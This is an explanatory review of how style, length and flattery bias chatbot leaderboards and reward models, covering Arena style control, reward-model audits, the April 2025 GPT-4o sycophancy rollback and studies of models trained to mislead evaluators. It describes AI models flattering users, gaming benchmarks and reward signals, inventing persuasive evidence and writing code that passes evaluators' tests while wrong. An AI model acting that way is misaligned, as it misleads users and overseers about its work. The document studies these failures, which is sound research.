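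Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas Dubois and colleagues estimated a separate one, φ, for each. A developer can exploit a separate coefficient by cutting weak answers down to a few characters. The formula then attributes the losses to the answers' short length and predicts a high win rate at normal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore limited the size of the length coefficient, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%.

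They could also test the correction in a way that Arena could not with its existing votes, by changing the length themselves. They asked the same models to answer the same questions as concisely as possible, normally, or in as much detail as possible:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
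| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Original | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral, but less for the other two models. The older GPT-4's win rate varied by 13.8 points before the correction and 12.2 after it, although the 12.2 points are a smaller share of a higher win rate. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

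Length control also raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking had no style control at that time, so Dubois and colleagues brought an AI judge closer to human votes that themselves favoured long answers. The AI judge probably favoured length more than people did. The higher correlation provides no evidence for removing the effect of length from the human votes, although it is sometimes taken as a reason to expect that length control will improve any ranking.

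### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

If style control removes mostly bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven capability benchmarks, using only models for which they could match the exact version. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
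|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
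| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered all seven correlations. None of the differences is statistically decisive, and the results aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in several rows. For the Epoch index, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054. The full adjustment lowered six correlations and raised one, again without a statistically decisive difference.

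The comparison also leaves out the most interesting cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved far on the public leaderboard but were not matched to the Epoch index. The index's benchmarks test science, maths and programming, but a voter may want help with something else, such as a polite letter to a landlord. A ranking could therefore become a better guide to writing letters without agreeing more closely with the index.

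Adjusting for formatting slightly raised agreement with all four Arena rankings that Zilinskas and colleagues tested, by 0.008 to 0.072. These differences were not decisive either. Because Arena's rankings also come from votes, comparing against them can show whether the two platforms agree, but not whether either measures ability.

The results have two possible explanations. Formatting may sway people regardless of content, so that style control removes a bias, or better models may organise their answers more clearly, so that it removes part of their quality. Models that format more have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but both explanations predict this because the ratings come from the same votes. The estimate for bold text is also larger among the lowest-rated models (20.3%) than among the highest-rated ones (13.5%). That could mean that formatting makes up for weak content,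 but votes determined which models counted as weak. Both explanations may be partly true, and measuring how much each contributes would require an experiment that changes the formatting while keeping the content the same.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This is sound advice for a public leaderboard, because its readers want different things. Someone who will read the answers on a screen may value good formatting and prefer the raw ranking. A developer whose software strips out all Markdown gains nothing from bold text and has more reason to use the ranking adjusted for formatting. A model near the top of both rankings is a safer choice for both readers than one whose rank differs by 30 places between them.

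### Running and reporting the analysis

An analyst can use Arena-Rank, the free software behind Arena's leaderboards, for which LMArena provides a worked example of style control. The main decisions concern what goes into the calculation and how to present the results:

1. **State the target quality and choose the features before fitting anything.** If completeness is part of the target, explain why the analysis should hold length equal at all. Choosing features after seeing the ranking allows an analyst to pick the version that favours a particular model.

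2. **Measure what the voter saw.** Leave out later turns and hidden reasoning, and check whether the platform displayed Markdown as formatting or as raw symbols.

3. **Choose a scale for each feature and report it.** Relative differences suit length, but they treat two headers against none the same as twenty against none. With plain differences, a few enormous answers can dominate the estimate, so Zilinskas and colleagues capped the top and bottom 1% in their full model.

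4. **Add the features in stages, using the same comparisons each time.** Fit the ordinary ranking first, then add formatting, then length and language. Report each feature's estimate alone and with the others, so that readers can see how much they overlap. Also report which comparisons drop out, since the vocabulary measure excludes answers shorter than 50 words and length seems to matter most in short answers.

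5. **Estimate the uncertainty in a way that allows for repeat voters.** The usual method, the bootstrap, recalculates the results on many random samples of the comparisons. If the data identify users, sample whole users instead, because one person's votes tend to resemble each other. compar:IA's data have no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues sampled whole weeks as a partial check. They also corrected for the number of features they tested, since testing many makes a chance finding more likely.

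6. **Repeat the analysis for different tasks, conversation lengths and ways of pairing models.** An average close to zero may combine a benefit for code with a cost for prose.

7. **Publish the raw and adjusted ratings together, with their confidence intervals.** Convert the coefficients into rating points or win rates, and say which features the adjustment holds equal. Describe the estimates as associations unless the analyst changed the features at random. Calling the adjusted list "ability without style" would claim more than the regression can establish.

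## Testing what reward models learn from biased votes

An auditor can't fully separate the effects of formatting and content using old votes, but can test a reward model by changing an answer's formatting without changing its words and checking whether the score changes. The test is useful even after a careful analysis of the votes, because a feature can affect the model's scores more than it affected the votes.

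### How a weak preference becomes a rule

Suppose longer answers win 60% of the votes in a dataset, and a reward model learns only this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, which correctly predicts a 60% chance of winning. But a developer who always picks the higher-scoring answer will pick the longer one every time, even though voters chose the shorter one in 40% of cases.

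Training a chatbot has a similar effect. If the chatbot writes five answers with the same content and the developer trains it to write more like the highest-scoring one, its answers will gradually get longer even if longer answers score only slightly higher.

A reward model can also overestimate a preference, for example by predicting that longer answers win 80% of the time when they win 60%. One likely reason is that length is much easier to detect than correctness. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, counting the answer with more net upvotes as the winner. Very early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of the test pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. With more training, the 82% figure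 hardly changed, while the 57% figure kept rising.

The models' choices also correlated more strongly with length than the forum votes did, which Wang and colleagues interpret as relying too much on length. Some of that gap would appear even if a model estimated the odds correctly, as in the example above, where length has a correlation of 0.2 with the votes and 1 with the reward model's choices. The correlation fell as the models and the training data grew, so larger models with more training were using other ways to tell good answers from bad ones. They also got steadily better at rejecting well-written answers that contained errors or missed the point.

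But more training on StackExchange did not improve predictions of Arena votes. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, predicted them better than one with 7 billion only after Wang and colleagues added length and Markdown to the calculation. A developer who chooses a reward model by its raw agreement with Arena votes might therefore reject the one that depends less on length. Reward models trained on chat votes may also behave differently, because forum readers and chatbot users may reward length for different reasons.

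### Building pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in chatbot answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Bharadwaj and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

GPT-4o made each pair by rewriting an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. The test compared the two rewrites and left out the original. GPT-4o may smooth a sentence or drop a detail whenever it rewrites something, so comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the feature.

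The researchers used 100 short questions from Arena to test length, structure and jargon. Testing sycophancy requires questions that express the user's opinion, so they generated 100 of these, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged four of the features, while three of the paper's authors judged vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

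Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and to three AI judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted how often each model preferred the exaggerated version and how often it disagreed with the human majority. They call the disagreement rate "miscalibration", although it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right.

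### Where the models and people disagreed

On average, the reward models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with people in about 40%, but the results varied widely by feature. The models favoured structure most, preferring the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs, so structure is the feature with the least evidence of a fault in the models.

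Length is a clearer problem. Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. If their choices on jargon were unrelated, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half, so the models' choices did not help predict which technical wording readers would accept. The models also chose vague answers in about 61% of pairs, much more often than people did.

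The AI judges favored sycophancy much more than the reward models did. The judges preferred the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People preferred it in about 50%, and the reward models did so slightly less often than people.

The overall figure of 40% probably makes the models look worse than they are. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the structured version of every pair. A majority of three people will then choose it in about 57% of pairs, while a reward model that has learned the 55% exactly will choose it every time. The model will disagree with the majority on about 43% of pairs even though its prediction is perfect.

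The human judgements were also inconsistent for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, or slightly less if some called ties. The rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so three different people could easily have reached the opposite majority on any one pair. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable than the verdicts on individual pairs. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), although the authors who judged vagueness knew what the test was for.

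Some pairs also differ in more than the intended feature. In the paper's example for vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one covers eight labelled topics. A reward model that picks the vague answer may be responding to the labels.

### What the training data can explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. Lists had won 65.5% of the time against answers that weren't lists, and answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions, while the reward model leaned towards them. This difference in direction matters more than the ratio the paper emphasizes, which is that the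 features were nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices.

The −0.12 comes from the rewritten pairs, not the training votes, so comparing it with +0.36 doesn't show that the models strengthened a pattern in their training data. For jargon, the models chose the technical version less often (47.5%) than it had won in the training data (54.4%). A plausible explanation is that technical words usually come with expert content, so answers that use them deserve to win about as often as they lose. GPT-4o's rewrites added the words without the expertise, and the reward models, unlike people, didn't notice that the words added nothing.

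For lists, the models' rate rose from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the rewritten pairs, but people's rate in those pairs was just as high. The study is therefore better evidence that reward models respond to empty jargon and padding than that they amplify bias in the votes.

### Retraining on counterfactual examples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the losing answer has the unwanted feature, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They made between 500 and 1,000 examples for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included 250 ordinary Arena comparisons so that the new examples would not shift the training data too far from normal conversations.

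Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version halved, from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Feature | Change in how often the model chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
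| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining clearly improved agreement with people only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, agreement may have fallen, although neither change is statistically clear. Before retraining, the models favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so training them to penalize both moved them away from people's preferences. A developer should run the paired test first and retrain only on features where the reward model and people differ.

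Retraining barely changed average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests general accuracy by having a reward model pick the better of two answers. A model retrained on length, jargon and vagueness together lost about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse measure of a reward model's usefulness.

The labels on the new examples are another weakness, because no person judged those examples. If the losing answer is a jumbled recipe, turning it into numbered steps could make it the better one, but it would still be labeled the loser.

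### How a few hundred examples can plant a preference

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how much data it takes to plant a formatting preference. They first made 200 pairs for each format by taking answers that contained it and removing it to create a second version. The two versions were otherwise identical, so an unbiased model should prefer the formatted one about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, about 76% for lists and 87% for emoji.

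The same test showed that correcting some biases can make another one worse. An open reward model called FsfairX chose lists in 68.5% of pairs. After other researchers retrained it to remove several biases other than formatting, it chose them in 84%.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a large set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and deleted every one that contained bold text or lists. They trained a reward model on the rest, then repeated the training with a few added pairs in which the formatted version always won:

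| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold preferred | Lists preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

At 0.7%, there were only a few hundred planted pairs. They had such a large effect partly because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, so nothing else could explain the label. Zhang and colleagues had also removed all the comparisons in which a formatted answer lost. Real platforms have many such comparisons, which would counteract the planted ones. The experiment therefore shows how easily a reward model learns a preference that nothing in its data contradicts, but not that any dataset becomes biased once 1% of its answers are formatted.

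They next used the reward models to train chatbots. A Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and direct preference optimisation trained the chatbot to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the one trained without planted pairs, so deleting formatted answers from the reward model's data was not enough to prevent the increase.

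The effect was stronger when the chatbot wrote new answers during training. Zhang and colleagues trained another version in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with new answers in each round. After one round, it used formatting about as much as a chatbot trained on all 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and it used still more after the later rounds. Proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method that also scores new answers during training, produced a similar increase. A chatbot learns to add asterisks much more easily than it learns to write better answers, so it picks up this shortcut quickly when its answers are scored repeatedly.

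### What people do when the style changes

All of these tests need a human standard, but people in experiments don't show one simple preference. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers. One prompt asked for a correct answer of about 100 words, and another asked for an answer of the same length with one minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number. Evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

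This shows that polish can outweigh accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because an answer that is too short may also leave out something the reader needs. Comparing the correct and incorrect answers of equal length is a cleaner test of whether evaluators notice the error at all.

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, tested tone in a task with a measurable outcome. Participants had to find an embassy on a map by asking a chatbot for directions. The chatbot was friendly to 155 people and curt to 157, but gave everyone the same route. Users of the friendly chatbot scored an average of 101.9 on a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for users of the curt one. In the friendly group, 76% found the right building, compared with 62% in the curt group.

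Other answers did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. On a seven-point scale, people rated the friendly chatbot 5.12 for naturalness and the direct one 4.92. For helpfulness, the ratings were 6.16 and 5.98. People were about equally likely to say they would have preferred to ask a human. A platform that asked only whether the chatbot had helped could have missed a 14-percentage-point difference in success.

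The satisfaction result partly reflects the questionnaire's wording. It includes statements such as "NAVI genuinely wanted to get to know me" (NAVI was the chatbot's name), which people will more readily agree with if the chatbot is friendly, whether or not its directions are good. The friendly chatbot was also instructed to repeat the directions patiently when someone got confused, while the direct one was instructed not to offer any clarification of its own, so some of the extra success may come from better help rather than tone.

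People who used chatbots more often were more satisfied but less likely to find the embassy. People who read the directions as plain written steps, without a chatbot, succeeded most often.

### Why controlled results can differ from votes

Longer answers tend to win on Arena, yet Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants usually preferred the shorter version. These results are compatible if extra length often adds information in ordinary votes but adds only words in a well-made test pair. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* that longer answers usually win because they contain more information. In their tests, all ten reward models gave the highest scores to detailed answers written by GPT-4 and the lowest to concise ones. But when GPT-4 acted as the judge, an answer copied out three times lost to the original.

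On a platform, bold text may appear more often in answers from better models. A test pair that differs only in bolding removes that link, but it also makes the bolding stand out because the reader has nothing else to compare. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a stronger human preference for structure in their test than in the training data, and they suggest this added prominence as one reason. A small effect in votes and a large one in an experiment can therefore both be accurate.

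How people give their judgement also matters. Derner and colleagues' participants each rated a single chatbot, so differences between people (some rate everything highly) obscured the effect of the style. A randomly chosen user of the friendly chatbot was more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the direct one about 60% of the time. If each person had seen both versions side by side, the preferred one might have won far more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants did see both answers, but they also had to explain their choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully than an Arena user who clicks and moves on.

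Developers should use attentive judges if they want to know what readers value on reflection. To explain a pattern in Arena's votes, they should instead copy Arena's conditions, including the freedom to vote carelessly.

### Running the test

An auditor should start with real prompts and answers from the dataset, because a feature may help with one type of request and hurt with another. The safest way to test formatting is to remove the symbols with a program, which leaves every word in place. To test length, jargon or tone, the auditor needs a language model to rewrite the text, and should have it rewrite both versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and publish the instructions.

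People should then check that the content is the same before anyone looks at the reward model's scores. They can list the claims in each version and discard any pair whose lists differ. The auditor should also measure the features that were supposed to stay constant, because a rewrite meant to add jargon may also be longer, and one meant to be vague may have added headings. Some pairs should be reworded by GPT-4o or a similar model without changing the feature being tested, to show how much rewriting alone changes the scores.

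Next, several people judge each pair on the same question, in random order and with a tie option, without knowing which feature is being tested. AI judges need to see every pair in both orders, since they may favour one position. With one verdict on each of 100 pairs, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, so detecting small differences requires several hundred pairs.

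When comparing the results, the auditor should convert the reward model's score differences into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and not only count which version scored higher. In this invented example, 400 pairs differ only in bold text:

| Measure | Result for the bold version |
|---|---|
| Reward model gives it the higher score | 90% of pairs |
| Reward model's average predicted chance of winning | 70% |
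| Share of individual human votes | 55% |

The reward model's 70% is a fairer comparison with the human 55% than its 90%, which exaggerates the problem by ignoring how small some of the score differences are. The 70% still shows that the reward model overestimates people's preference for bold text. On the chess rating scale, bold text is worth about 147 points to the model and about 35 to people. If the human share had also been 70%, the reward model would have learned the preference correctly, and the developer would have to decide whether to reward it.

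The auditor can also add pairs in which the feature competes with quality, such as a correct answer in plain text against a neatly formatted one with a planted error. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, it weights formatting heavily enough to do damage in training. Finally, the auditor can have a chatbot write 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts, select the answer to each prompt that the reward model scores highest, and compare how often the feature appears in the selected answers and in the full set. This takes far less compute than training a chatbot and shows whether a small difference in scores is enough to change what users would see.

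## Judging user approval as a training signal

User votes and thumbs-up clicks can reward flattery as well as quality. Repeated training can turn even a slight user preference for flattery into a chatbot's habit, as with bold text, because a chatbot needs no knowledge to produce either.

### How reward rises while quality stalls

Suppose that approval depends on an answer's quality, *Q*, and its flattery, *F*, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

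$$R = Q + 0.5F$$

A point of quality therefore earns twice as much reward as a point of flattery. A user says she wants to resign tomorrow without notice and asks whether that is wise. The chatbot writes four answers:

| Answer | Quality | Flattery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| C | 5.8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| D | 6.0 | 3 | 7.5 |

Training makes the chatbot write more like D, although B is the best answer. The four answers differ little in quality because the same model wrote them with the same knowledge of employment law. They differ more in flattery because the model can add "what a brave decision" to any of them. Flattery therefore decides which answer wins, even though it counts for half as much as quality.

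Suppose the chatbot's typical answer becomes as flattering as D, and its next four answers vary around that level in the same way. After three such rounds, average flattery has risen from 1.5 to 6 and average reward from 6.75 to 9, while average quality is still 6. The chatbot could have received the same reward by raising its average quality to 8.25 instead, but that would have required learning a good deal of employment law.

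Quality can also fall, because to please this user fully, the chatbot may have to agree that leaving without notice is fine. The reward keeps rising as long as each extra point of flattery lowers quality by less than half a point.

A reward model trained on votes for and against mildly flattering answers has few extremely flattering ones in its training data, so it may keep giving higher scores to more flattering answers past the point where users would find them tiresome.

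Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that help explain which exploits a developer will notice. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as correctness. The human reward is what people give after a limited look at the answer, and the training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward. If a chatbot exploits a flaw that exists only in the imitation, for instance by writing garbled summaries that score well, anyone who reads its answers can see the problem. If it exploits a weakness that people share, human approval rises too, and asking more people of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

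### How the exploit enters the next dataset

Once the developer releases the flattering chatbot, its answers appear in new comparisons. It will often also be better than its predecessor in ways unrelated to flattery, so the new votes combine the effects of flattery and those other improvements.

Suppose the new model would win 60% of votes against the old one on better content alone, and 55% on flattery alone. If the effects add up in the Bradley–Terry model, the new model wins about 65%. A reward model that easily detects flattery but barely detects better content could attribute the whole advantage to flattery. It would then overestimate the effect of flattery on the log-odds by a factor of three, and training would reward the next chatbot even more for flattery.

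If rival developers train on similar votes, most answers on the platform may eventually flatter the user. Few comparisons would then include a plainer answer, so the votes could no longer show whether people would prefer one. An auditor who finds that flattery won in the old data and is everywhere in the new data might conclude that users have a lasting preference for it. A platform can guard against this by including some older models, or models trained without the approval signal, in its comparisons so that users still have an alternative.

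### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

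OpenAI trains such updates with several weighted reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate how that could happen with invented numbers, suppose one extra point of flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.3 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.5. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs have 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.24 + 0.10 = −0.14, so training discourages it. If only the weights change, to 60% and 40%, the total becomes −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02 and training begins to encourage flattery,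 even though each signal might still look sensible alone.

The update did well in most tests before launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give a small group the new version and compare them with the rest. But the A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly repeated the signal OpenAI had just added to training. Their good results were therefore weak evidence that the signal was safe to use.

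Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during internal hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. It launched the model because of positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

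The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is more certain about the events than about their cause:

| Claim | How OpenAI presents it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Fact |
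| Offline evaluations and A/B tests looked favourable | Fact |
| Some expert testers had doubts before the launch | Fact |
| Several changes combined to cause the sycophancy | "Early assessment"; each "may have played a part" |
| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

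OpenAI does not report training the same update without the thumbs ratings, which would have isolated their effect. The episode is therefore good evidence that favourable user feedback can accompany a bad update, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused this one. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems, such as hallucination or personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests and consider an opt-in trial phase. In its first account, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It said that when collecting and using feedback, it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given seconds after an answer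 can't measure.

### Do people prefer an answer that takes their side?

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, participants chose the more sycophantic of two answers only about half the time. But they were judging replies to opinions the researchers had generated, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested more personal approval.

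They first measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The sample contains no posts where the community sided with the writer, so a model that made many mistakes in both directions would also score badly.

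In the first of two experiments with people, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

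The later version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title adds an experiment with 801 people. It used the imagined disputes again but told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after a supportive reply, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
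|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 | about +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 | about +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 | about +0.46 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Participants also trusted the supportive AI more. In the first and last experiments, they rated themselves about 13% more likely to use it again.

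Labelling the reply as AI-written lowered its ratings for trust and quality but did not significantly reduce its influence on people's judgements. A warm, informal style did not significantly change that influence either. Supportive replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

The preference was modest. Judging by its confidence interval, the quality gap in the live chat is about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the supportive group would give the AI a higher rating than one from the critical group about 59% of the time. But a small preference can matter a great deal in training, as the resignation example showed.

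The biggest limitation is that nobody received a neutral reply. Participants in the live chat may have liked the supportive AI, or they may have disliked the other AI, which condemned them whatever they said. A good friend would probably ask what the other person had said before taking a side, but the experiments didn't test whether people would rate that reply above the supportive one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and report that people often read attempts at neutral replies as approval.

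The real conflicts also had no independent verdict, so some participants may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that supportive replies distorted judgement, because the Reddit community had found the writer at fault. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the conversation, so we can't tell from them whether people were still pleased a month later or whether anyone apologised in real life.

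### Answers that convince people who cannot check them

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval also helps a model get people to accept its factual mistakes. In a reading task, the model saw a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to test a program.

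The researchers trained small models with three different rewards. For the reading task, one reward came from a model trained on Arena votes and another from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the model earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated evaluators' habit of trying only a few simple inputs.

| Training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
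|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues limited the columns on wrong answers to questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed.

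After training, the reading model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. One incorrect program from the trained model passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while an incorrect program from before training failed its evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but made more mistakes.

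In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that these results are a natural consequence of ordinary training, which is how many later papers cite them. They found that the training code for the reading task cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training with the Arena-based reward, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could earn a reward mainly by learning to argue well.

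The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer chatbot model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened and removed the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. They say reward hacking disappeared in that run too, because they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. The run could still count as reward hacking under the broader definition, in which a model raises its reward without improving.

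In a reply within the forum version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common in training. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model for reading to imitate people who lack time to check a long document. But their evaluators had three minutes with the story, and a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of it from the chatbot. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often normal training misleads people.

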